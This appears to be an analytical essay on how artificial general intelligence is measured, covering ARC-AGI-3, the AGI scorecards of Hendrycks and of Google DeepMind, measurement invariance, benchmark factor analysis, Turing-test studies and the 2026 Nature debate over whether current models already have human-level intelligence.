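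ARC Prize's refusal to treat success on its games as proof of AGI follows from its definition, although someone could object that it changed its standard, having once presented its human data as proof that AGI had not arrived. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and 135 games on a coloured grid cover very few human skills. The definition is weak because no finite test can show that a system could learn any skill, and ARC Prize has not said what result would be enough.

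### Has the model acquired the ability or learned the format?

A model that solves a benchmark may have acquired the ability it was meant to test, or only a method that works for questions in that form. Researchers can easily mistake one for the other, as the Winograd schemas showed. ARC-AGI-1 had a similar weakness. In the 2020 competition, the entries together solved 49 per cent of the hidden puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible rules.

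*ARC-AGI-3* describes another route, in which a developer has a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions. The puzzles in the test are then no longer very new to the model. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours for the numbers, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The model had evidently learned the format, though this does not prove that it would have failed without that knowledge.

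For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games deliberately unlike the public ones. It also checked whether a single program could solve two games and be less than half as long as two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar. These precautions make it hard to explain Astra's score of 99.9 per cent by memory of particular games. Astra's notes, which record each game's objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand, are further evidence against that explanation. But all the games share the same grid, controls and style of level, and training on thousands of invented games could teach a model how to explore this kind of world. We can't tell from the published results how much of Astra's success came from such practice.

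Researchers could find out by changing the format and keeping the knowledge required the same. They might turn the games into scenes in a three-dimensional room, for example, after checking that the model can see the objects and work the controls. People would probably do somewhat worse as well, so the useful figure is

extra loss = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

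If the model's score fell from 98 to 60 per cent and people's fell from 70 to 65, the model would have lost 33 points more than people did, which would suggest that much of its skill was tied to the grid. If the model fell only to 92, it would have lost one point more than people did, and it would be much harder to argue that it had only learned the format.

Developers could run a more direct test by training two copies of a model, one with grid games and one without, and giving both unfamiliar tasks that depend on the same core knowledge. If practice on the games taught the first copy something general about objects, it should do better than the second at following tangled lines or finding hidden food. Outsiders can't do this without access to the training, but they can give a finished model those other tasks and see whether its scores on them have risen along with its ARC score.

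Comparing how people and models learn is less decisive. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that people and AI systems find different ARC-AGI-1 puzzles difficult, and takes this as a sign that they reason differently. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) presents recordings of people thinking aloud as they play ARC-AGI-3. Comparing these with records of models playing could show whether a model notices a rule at the same point as a person. But a model that learns differently from people may still have learned the rule, and only a new situation that depends on the rule would show whether the model can use it.

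## Two scorecards for artificial general intelligence

A definition of AGI that covers every skill a person could learn, like ARC Prize's, is too broad to use as a checklist. Two groups of researchers have each listed ten mental abilities on which to score an AI system. A system that lacks an ability all people share could still do well on such a list, either because the list leaves that ability out or because the scoring hides the gap.

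### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten areas worth 10 per cent each, and only a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. The areas come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that has shaped most major intelligence tests since about 2000.

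| Area | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
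| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

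GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may score much higher. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that anyone can try on a model and grade. They prefer this to a fixed set of questions, which rarely covers everything an ability involves and which developers can train a model to pass. However, two graders may give the same model different totals.

Some of the tasks test abilities that nearly every adult has, such as knowing what happens to the bottle and recognising that a shopper who hasn't opened a can doesn't know what is wrong inside. Many well-educated adults would fail others, such as those on calculus, the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100 per cent describes someone who has mastered all the areas, not just anyone with a degree.

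The scorecard weights both kinds of task alike. Common sense is one of five parts of general knowledge and is worth 2 per cent of the total, the same as calculus. A system with no common sense could in principle score 98 per cent, though it would probably lose marks elsewhere too, since many of the other tasks require some common sense. Movement and touch carry no marks, because the scorecard is meant to cover only the mind.

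### What factor analysis can find

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on factor analysis, which groups tests by how people's scores on them correlate. Suppose people who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at spelling, and people who can rotate shapes in their heads also tend to be good at mazes, but the two pairs of tests are only weakly related. An analyst would conclude that there are two broad abilities, one verbal and one visual, with perhaps a general factor above them. After a century of such analyses, the theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom.

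In a fifth test, people might watch a ball roll behind a screen and say whether it still exists. Everyone would get full marks. Because the scores would not vary, the test would drop out of the analysis, just as it would when researchers look for a general factor. It could not join the verbal or visual group, or form a group of its own. The more completely people share an ability, the less likely it is to appear in a theory that researchers build this way.

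Long-term memory did make the list, because people differ in how well they remember. One person recalls 14 words from a list after an hour and another recalls 6, and people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others. Once the theory includes memory, a researcher can give a machine a much easier memory task, such as recalling an address from that morning. Factor analysis can therefore lead researchers to an ability everyone shares if people have different amounts of it. It is much less likely to find one that doesn't vary among healthy adults, such as knowing that the ball still exists.

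### A zero for long-term memory

The best argument for the scorecard is that it revealed a weakness an exam result would not have shown. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which has its own row on the scorecard. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics, reading and writing, but could not stably learn and keep something from recent experience, which all healthy adults do all the time. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that many of their tasks look simple for people and that the systems they tested could solve only about half.

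Whether the zero is fair depends on what counts as the system. Developers often work around the problem by giving a model a very long record of earlier work to read, or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that reading a long record takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that searching retrieves facts without the model learning them.

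But people use diaries, and a client who wants a designer to remember last week's instructions may not care where the designer keeps them. The score of zero is for models without memory software. Such software can matter a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's much higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features show. A test lasting several weeks could show whether a system with memory software remembers as reliably as a person.

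### Strengths that offset weaknesses

Compensatory scoring lets strength in one ability offset weakness in another, while conjunctive scoring requires a pass in each. Adding up marks is compensatory. Out of ten, GPT-5's scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which gives

average = 57/100 = 57 per cent

A system with 5.7 in every area would have the same total, but it could remember some of what it was told yesterday and would be worse at mathematics. A conjunctive rule might demand at least 5 in each area, and GPT-5 would fail, since it reaches 5 in only five of the ten. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is a compromise:

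geometric mean = (9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

With this formula a high score can still make up for a low one, but nothing can make up for a zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues do require full marks in every ability for a total of 100 per cent. The problem lies in totals below 100, which people naturally read as a measure of progress towards general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and zero for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

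Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total that penalises uneven results. It uses a family of averages:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the ten scores as percentages, and p sets how much a strength can offset a weakness. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula becomes the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Fourati then averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1.

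| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all p from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati gives GPT-5 an average of 58, and Hendrycks and colleagues give it 57. Fourati also gives a geometric mean of 16, although the true value is zero because GPT-5 scores 0 on memory. The 16 comes from replacing that zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on the number chosen. With GPT-5's published scores, a floor of 0.0001 per cent gives a geometric mean of about 15, and a floor of 1 per cent gives 39. A grader who can't tell a memory score of 0 from one of 1 therefore can't estimate the geometric mean reliably. By contrast, Fourati imagines a real improvement, in which a successor to GPT-5 scores 30 per cent on memory instead of 0. This would raise the ordinary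 average by only 3 points but the geometric mean from zero to 54.

The combined measure has its own difficulty: one number can't be right for every job, because the right total depends on whether the job requires all the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about a system with nine perfect scores and a zero for memory. Its ordinary average is 90, its geometric mean is 0 and, without a floor, its average over all p is about 36. A system that scored 36 per cent in every area would also get 36. The uneven system is plainly better for translating a letter, but the even one might be better for looking after a patient who explained yesterday which tablets make her sick. Fourati agrees that no single figure captures general intelligence and would report the ordinary average as well.

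Fourati defends the stricter measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10 and 18 per cent in two versions. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things on different scales, and Fourati could have matched 58 per cent by choosing an easier test.

High scores also compensate for low ones within each area. GPT-5 gets 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, with 4 points for recognising speech, 2 for its own voice, and none for telling speech sounds apart, for rhythm or for judging music. When Fourati took geometric means within the areas too, the auditory score fell from about 60 per cent to nearly zero, and reasoning from 70 to 19. But plenty of people can't keep a rhythm, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. If a conjunctive test has ten independent requirements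 and 90 per cent of people meet each one, only 35 per cent (0.9^10) meet them all. If 99 per cent meet each one, 90 per cent meet them all. Real abilities tend to go together, which would raise both figures, but requiring a pass in everything is fair only if nearly everyone has every ability on the list. Conjunctive scoring therefore suits shared competences much better than calculus or music.

### Google DeepMind's framework

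In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a scorecard that relies less on differences between people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and self-restraint, problem solving, and social cognition.

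They drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. These methods can identify abilities that all healthy adults have. For example, a patient who can no longer recognise objects after a stroke shows that recognising objects is a distinct ability, even though healthy people hardly differ in it. The full list includes counting objects in a scene, understanding how physical things behave, and remembering to buy milk when you get to the shop.

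The researchers propose to test a system in three stages:

1. Give it many tasks for each faculty. Some should isolate a single ability, some should be easy for people, and the formats should vary. Developers should not have seen the questions, and an outside party should check the tests and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions and with the same tools.
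3. Calculate for each faculty what percentage of these people the system outperforms, and publish the ten results as a profile.

The second stage would add a robust comparison with human performance, which Burnell and colleagues say existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack. Requiring participants to have a secondary education would exclude some of the adults most likely to fail, so the results would not describe adults in general. This should make little difference for an ability that people acquire before they start school.

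Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and customers use them together. They admit that this causes problems, since a system that can search the internet would pass a test of historical knowledge without remembering any history. They say people taking the test should at least have the same tools.

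The paper contains no scores for a real system. Its three example profiles and the human scores behind them are invented. The researchers found large gaps in the available tests, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to fill some of them. Entrants had until 16 April to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, with results due on 1 June. The contest can produce good questions, but comparing AI systems with people also requires giving those questions to a representative sample of people.

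### Percentiles on questions that nearly everyone passes

The third stage has the same problem with easy questions. Suppose 1,000 adults answer 20 questions about hidden objects, and 980 get all 20 right, 15 get 19 and five get 18. The table shows how four AI systems would compare with them.

| System's score | Share of people it outperforms | Counting ties as half | Counting ties as wins |
|---|---|---|---|
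| 20 | 2% | 51% | 100% |
| 19 | 0.5% | 1.25% | 2% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If 98 per cent of people get a perfect score on a test, a system that also gets a perfect score outperforms only the other 2 per cent. Read literally, the rule would place it far below the typical person. Counting ties as half a win gives a sensible 51 per cent, but then no system could ever reach the 99th percentile, the highest level that Burnell and colleagues describe. Counting ties as full wins solves that, but a single mistake then takes the system from the top of the scale to almost the bottom. None of the three versions distinguishes a system that gets half the questions right from one that gets none, whereas the share of correct answers does, with scores of 50 per cent and zero.

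When a test mixes easy and hard questions, the total score can still hide failures on the easy ones. Suppose a memory test has 20 easy questions and 20 hard ones, each worth one mark. Nearly everyone gets all the easy questions right, and the typical person also gets 10 of the hard ones, for a total of 30. A system that gets all the hard questions right but only 12 of the easy ones scores 32. It ranks above most people although it fails eight questions that nearly everyone gets right.

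Burnell and colleagues do ask for tasks that isolate particular abilities, and a reader could find the eight failures if testers publish the results for each task. They also suggest item response theory as a better way to calculate each faculty's score. In those models, anyone able enough to pass the hardest questions is almost certain to pass the easiest. The system in the example breaks that pattern, so even a carefully calculated single estimate of its ability would describe it badly.

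### Does a test mean the same thing for a machine?

Psychologists have a name for the property that is missing in such a case. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the formal definition of measurement invariance. If X is a test taker's answers, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the trait the test is meant to measure, and F is the probability distribution of the answers, then a test is invariant when

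F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

In words, once we know how much of the trait test takers have, knowing which group they belong to tells us nothing more about how they will answer. To check this, psychologists often assume that the answer to each question i follows a straight line:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here α_i is the expected score of someone whose trait is at zero on the scale, λ_i (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε_i is noise. Researchers estimate α_i and λ_i separately in each group and compare them. If only the loadings match, the test has a weaker form of invariance, which is not enough to compare the groups' average scores.

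Every person passes the earlier question about a coin in a closed box, so for people α is 1 and λ is 0. The program always fails it, so its α and λ are both 0. The loadings are identical, but the starting points are as far apart as they can be. An analyst who wanted a test that worked equally well for both groups might delete the question because it fails invariance, and would lose the only evidence of what the program lacks.

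Sühr and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. They argue that developers adjust a psychological test to a particular population, and that its scores may not mean the same thing outside that population. We would learn little about a five-year-old from an exam for teenagers, for example, and a machine may not have the trait being tested in the same form. They also think the practice does harm, because reports that a model passed the bar exam encourage people to trust AI more than they should. In one case of misplaced trust, a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

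In their own example, they gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire a hundred times and examined its answers to a statement about being inventive, which is supposed to reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the statement's loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 36 per cent (0.60²) of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so it accounted for only about 6 per cent. The researchers had to leave 18 of the 60 statements out of the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. The same lack of variation hinders an analyst who looks for shared competences in human data.

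This is good evidence against reading a personality into GPT-4's answers, but weaker evidence about tests of ability. A hundred runs of one model differ mainly by chance, whereas 470 people differ in lasting ways, so one would expect a weaker loading from the runs. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. Nobody has settled what a representative sample of AI models would be, because thousands of them are variants of a few originals.

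Their objection applies to some statements about AI much more than to others. "GPT-5 has the memory of a severely amnesic patient" is valid only if the same trait lies behind the model's answers and the patient's. "GPT-5 could not recall the address it had heard that morning" is a criterion-referenced reading, which doesn't need invariance, only that the examiner asked properly. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both this critique and *A Definition of AGI*. The two positions are compatible if the scorecard is a list of tasks that a system can or can't do, but they conflict if someone reads 57 per cent as an amount of human intelligence.

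A machine may pass a task by a route that people don't use, so a success still calls for some caution. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI researchers can investigate this in a way that psychologists cannot, by altering the system and testing it again. An ability that all healthy people share doesn't vary among them, but a researcher can make it vary in a machine, for example by switching off the system's memory software and checking whether its recall score falls. If it does, the score depends on that software. If it doesn't, the system must be getting the answers some other way.

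### Scores that rise together

Some evidence suggests that tests of AI have something in common. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. In people, the figure is typically 40 to 60 per cent. Ilić and Gignac recommended calling the factor achievement, not intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

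Krakauer looked at whether the factor changes over time, using published scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen of the models had complete results on five common benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Part of this reflects progress, since newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77 per cent, and all the correlations were still positive.

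He then dropped the science benchmark and divided the models by release date.

| Released | Models | Average correlation | Variation due to the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last two columns are closely related. If k tests all correlate equally at r, the main factor accounts for a share

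(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation. Four tests with a correlation of 0.90 give 92.5 per cent, and with 0.73 they give 80 per cent, close to the reported figures. In the last row the formula gives only 57 per cent, because the correlations there are very unequal.

Krakauer thinks the factor weakened because laboratories stopped building models in the same way. Until early 2024, they mostly trained larger models on more data, which improved all abilities together. Later, some began to specialise in long chains of reasoning or in code. This explanation is plausible, but four models on four tests are too few to show whether the last drop is more than chance, and a stricter test did not confirm a second factor in any of the larger groups. If the decline from 92 to 64 per cent is real, it has become riskier to infer a new model's untested abilities from a few benchmark scores.

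These correlations answer part of the objection to human tests. The scores are not arbitrary, and within a group of similar models, a high score on one benchmark is some evidence of a high score on another. But the correlations don't show that the common factor is the one found in people. Models trained with more computing power and data would do better on all the benchmarks whatever the benchmarks measured, a possibility Sühr and colleagues raise. Most of the benchmarks were also written for machines, so comparing factor loadings between models and people would require giving the benchmarks to a large sample of people.

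Factor analysis of AI models, like factor analysis of people, misses abilities that do not vary. Krakauer notes that a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis when the leading models all score near 100 per cent, because no variation is left. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so memory storage could not contribute to any factor in a comparison of those two models either. Sühr and colleagues want new tests based on traits that meaningfully distinguish AI models from one another. Developers who followed that advice strictly would drop any task that every model fails, just as developers of human tests drop questions that every person passes.

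## The 2026 claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent on their scorecard for AGI. A few months later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a short opinion piece in Nature, that the best language models already have general intelligence. The four academics work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. Much of the disagreement that followed was over what a machine's good answers reveal about its other abilities.

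### The argument in Nature

The four start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they look for both breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They set no exact threshold and judge other cases by comparison with people, who clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which clearly lack it.

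They don't require a system to be perfect, to master every field, to work like a human brain or to surpass people. No individual person is perfect or knows everything, so they think it is unfair to ask this of a machine.

They accept three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which they call the Turing-test level. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't demand because few people achieve it. They say that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence is the best explanation. They argue that we reason the same way about other people, judging their intelligence from conversation and problem-solving without looking inside their heads.

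Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their answers to objections, and *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes others.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Models have no picture of the physical world | It is enough to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| Models know only words | Language contains much of what people know about the world, and models use it to help design experiments |
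| Models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent even if it only spoke to us by radio |
| Models have no goals of their own | An oracle that speaks only when asked can still be intelligent |
| Models need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year |
| Models confidently state falsehoods | People have false memories and biases too |

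Some of these answers are stronger than others. The one about chess works only if intelligence means what a system can do now, whereas by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. The answer about falsehoods leaves out a difference that a reader of Daily Nous pointed out. A philosophy professor makes mistakes but can usually say which of her answers are shaky, and the reader doubted that a language model can.

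Daniel Story, another commenter, found a problem in Chen and colleagues' answer about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do. Some of those tasks involve moving about and handling things, yet they call it biased to insist on them. Leaving out movement also leaves out many shared abilities, such as carrying a tray through a crowded room.

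### Five minutes of conversation

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. In the standard version, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine at the same time and has to say which is which.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Bergen who co-wrote the Nature comment) ran this version and released the results in March 2025. They recruited 284 people, 126 from among students at their university and 158 through an online recruitment service. The conversations lasted five minutes. They told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

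| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the young person | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the young person | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without that role | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without that role | 21% |

The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reports that the published version also covers 15-minute conversations.

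Judges who could not tell the two partners apart would pick the model as the human half the time. They picked it in 73 per cent of games, so they must have noticed some difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The role also doubled GPT-4.5's rate, though it presumably gave the model no new knowledge of the world, so the test evidently measures manner as well as ability.

Earlier experiments suggest the same. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had judges talk to one partner at a time. The judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and real people 67 per cent. Their reasons had more to do with style and social behaviour than with traditional signs of intelligence. Communications of the ACM describes another early version, in which judges took ELIZA for a human in 27 per cent of games and GPT-3.5 in 14 per cent, although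 GPT-3.5 could do far more. Jones suggested that the test might show a flexible social intelligence, but thought it hard to say whether it could identify general intelligence.

Even so, a conversation can test things that an exam leaves out. The judge can base the next question on the last answer, return to something the partner said earlier, or make a joke and see how the partner responds. The partner has to work out what a vague remark means and notice when the subject has changed. A judge can also ask Davis's question about folding a watermelon. But a judge can ask only a few such questions in five minutes, and most people have no practice in choosing them.

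### Why a few answers are enough from a person

Chen and colleagues say that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than we already have for models. We do behave this way. Most strangers could not win an olympiad medal, but after two minutes with one on a train we assume, without any demonstration, that she can recognise her sister, knows that her coat is still in the wardrobe at home, and could find her way out of the station.

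However, we also know that she is a human being. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this point on Daily Nous in reply to the comment. He argued that knowing an answer came from a person, especially one without a phone to consult, is evidence about how the person produced it, and that using this evidence is not bias against machines. He compared this to a shopper who can normally recognise an apple at a glance, but would be right to look more closely if she knew that people had been working hard to make imitation apples.

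A standard rule of probability shows how much of our confidence comes from each source:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with the ability / chance without it)

Suppose that 99 adults in 100 have some ability, and that a good conversation is twice as likely from someone who has it than from someone who lacks it. A good conversation then doubles the odds that the speaker has the ability. For an adult stranger, this raises the probability from 99 per cent to 99.5 per cent. Nobody knows the starting probability for a machine, but if it is 50 per cent, the same conversation raises it to 67 per cent. The conversation is equally informative in both cases, but we were almost certain about the stranger before she spoke.

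An examiner makes the same inference when a law graduate passes the bar exam. People's abilities usually occur together, so we can infer some abilities we haven't tested from the fact that someone is human. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. Her claim about AI is probably too strong for benchmarks, since Krakauer found that models' scores on several of them rose together. But those benchmarks do not show whether a high-scoring model can also follow a tangled line.

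### How varied successes can add up

The best reply for Chen and colleagues is that evidence can replace the missing background knowledge, so nobody has to assume that the machine resembles a person. In the example, each good result doubles the odds, so seven independent good results would raise a machine's odds from even to 128 to 1, above the stranger's starting odds of 99 to 1. This may be why Chen and colleagues put so much weight on the range of things models can do.

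Research on animals offers a precedent. Asterisk's *Are we smart enough to know how smart AIs are* recounts that scientists in the mid-twentieth century considered it taboo to attribute mental states to animals, and that later work found complex cognition in apes, then in crows and parrots, and recently in octopuses and honey bees. Octopuses are only distantly related to us, so researchers could not simply infer their abilities from ours.

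The seven results must be independent, though, and bear on the ability in question. Seven similar conversations may provide little more evidence than one. The choice of what to test also matters. If a system lacks five of 100 shared abilities, a researcher who tests four at random has an 81 per cent chance of missing all five gaps. Testing 40 at random reduces that chance to 7 per cent. But if all five gaps are among ten abilities that nobody tests, even success on the other 90 will reveal none of them. Olympiad medals and doctoral problems add many successes in areas where tests already exist.

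Chen and colleagues can also reply that nobody could prove they have every ability. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe memory loss. He thinks these people still have general intelligence.

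This is a good reason not to make any single ability a condition of general intelligence, but it is less useful for predicting what a system can do. If someone has amnesia, we know roughly what is missing and can still assume that she recognises a cup or understands a request. We can't infer which other abilities a model has from its failure to remember yesterday's conversation.

### Replies about measurement

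Several critics dispute what the evidence measures. In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects mainly to the question of whether AI already has human-level intelligence. He describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and says the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat them as one thing. He thinks the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

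Chen and colleagues accept part of this. They write that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence of varying "level and profile". They could therefore agree that general intelligence is a tangle of abilities and argue that models have enough of them. But they would then have to say which abilities are needed and how many, and they don't provide a list. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo uses a worry like Magnus's as a practical guide and lists 14 abilities to assess separately in AI systems, since they may not occur together.

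In a letter to Nature, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus raise a different objection, that success on benchmarks does not show that a system is flexible and reliable elsewhere. A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cites medical tests on which models still answered accurately after researchers had removed key information. If a model can give the correct diagnosis without seeing the scan, its answer is not evidence that it can read scans.

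They also describe a comparison of how people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while models gave confident verdicts even if the uncertainty was stated in the material. Someone who counted only matching verdicts would have missed this difference. It concerns knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, one of the abilities that Davis said exams leave out.

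Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that figure also depends on costs and how quickly firms change. Chen and colleagues reject economic standards for judging intelligence, with some reason, since many intelligent people add little to productivity.

In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter said that researchers had found models deciding cases more like law students than like judges. He explained that models learn from written judgments, but appeal judges often leave their decisive reasons out of them. Another commenter asked what "it" refers to in the question "Is it intelligent?", because the boundary around a model is partly a matter of convention. This matters in practice because the same model can score very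 differently in two harnesses.

### Replies about the nature of mind

Better tests would not satisfy every critic. In a second letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026), Alfredo Vannacci argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two black boxes, although only the human mind is one. In his view, engineers know how language models work because they built them to predict pieces of text statistically. He thinks this is enough to explain the models' behaviour without attributing intelligence to them.

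This argument is weak because knowing how engineers trained a system doesn't explain how it reaches a particular answer. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but don't understand why they succeeded. A complete account of the brain's cells might also explain everything a person says, but few people would conclude from it that she isn't intelligent.

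In a separate objection of this kind, Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine that only looked up the replies would pass any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. The example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. It doesn't show that language models work like the table, and Maudlin accepts that such a table would be too large to build. He thinks an intelligent system has to produce its answers in a way suitably similar to ours.

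*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the whole claim depends on functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not on what it is made of. Will Conner, on Daily Nous, suggests that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing new goals, and that the oracle example assumes otherwise. These are disagreements about what the word "intelligence" should mean. An employer who wants to know whether a system will notice a missing photograph doesn't need to resolve them, because the answer is the same either way.

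### What would change their minds

Vannacci states what evidence he would need. The other entries in this table follow from what each side has argued.

| Who | What should change their view |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Leading models keep failing a range of simple mental tasks that nearly all adults pass, even with good software and clear instructions |
| Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus | Models stay reliable on unfamiliar tasks and hold back when the evidence is poor |
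| Magnus | A single underlying ability turns out to explain performance across the tangle, in people and in machines |
| Maudlin | Research inside the models shows that they reach answers in much the same way as people |
| Vannacci | A system behaves in ways that its known mechanism cannot fully explain |

Chen and colleagues rightly object to critics who always predict failure just beyond what models can currently do, because such a prediction can never be wrong. But they already treat movement, independent goals and efficient learning as inessential. If they did the same with memory, and then with keeping track of hidden objects, no failure could count against their own claim either. They could avoid this by naming in advance the core abilities and the level a system has to reach in each.

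Vannacci's condition may be impossible to meet. A computer program's mechanism produces everything the program does, so even a machine with every human ability would fail his test. Maudlin's condition is easier to investigate, with the kind of experiment on altered systems that Sühr and colleagues describe. Maudlin answered "No, of course not" when a reader asked whether excellent results alone could ever persuade him.

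## What a test of shared competence would require

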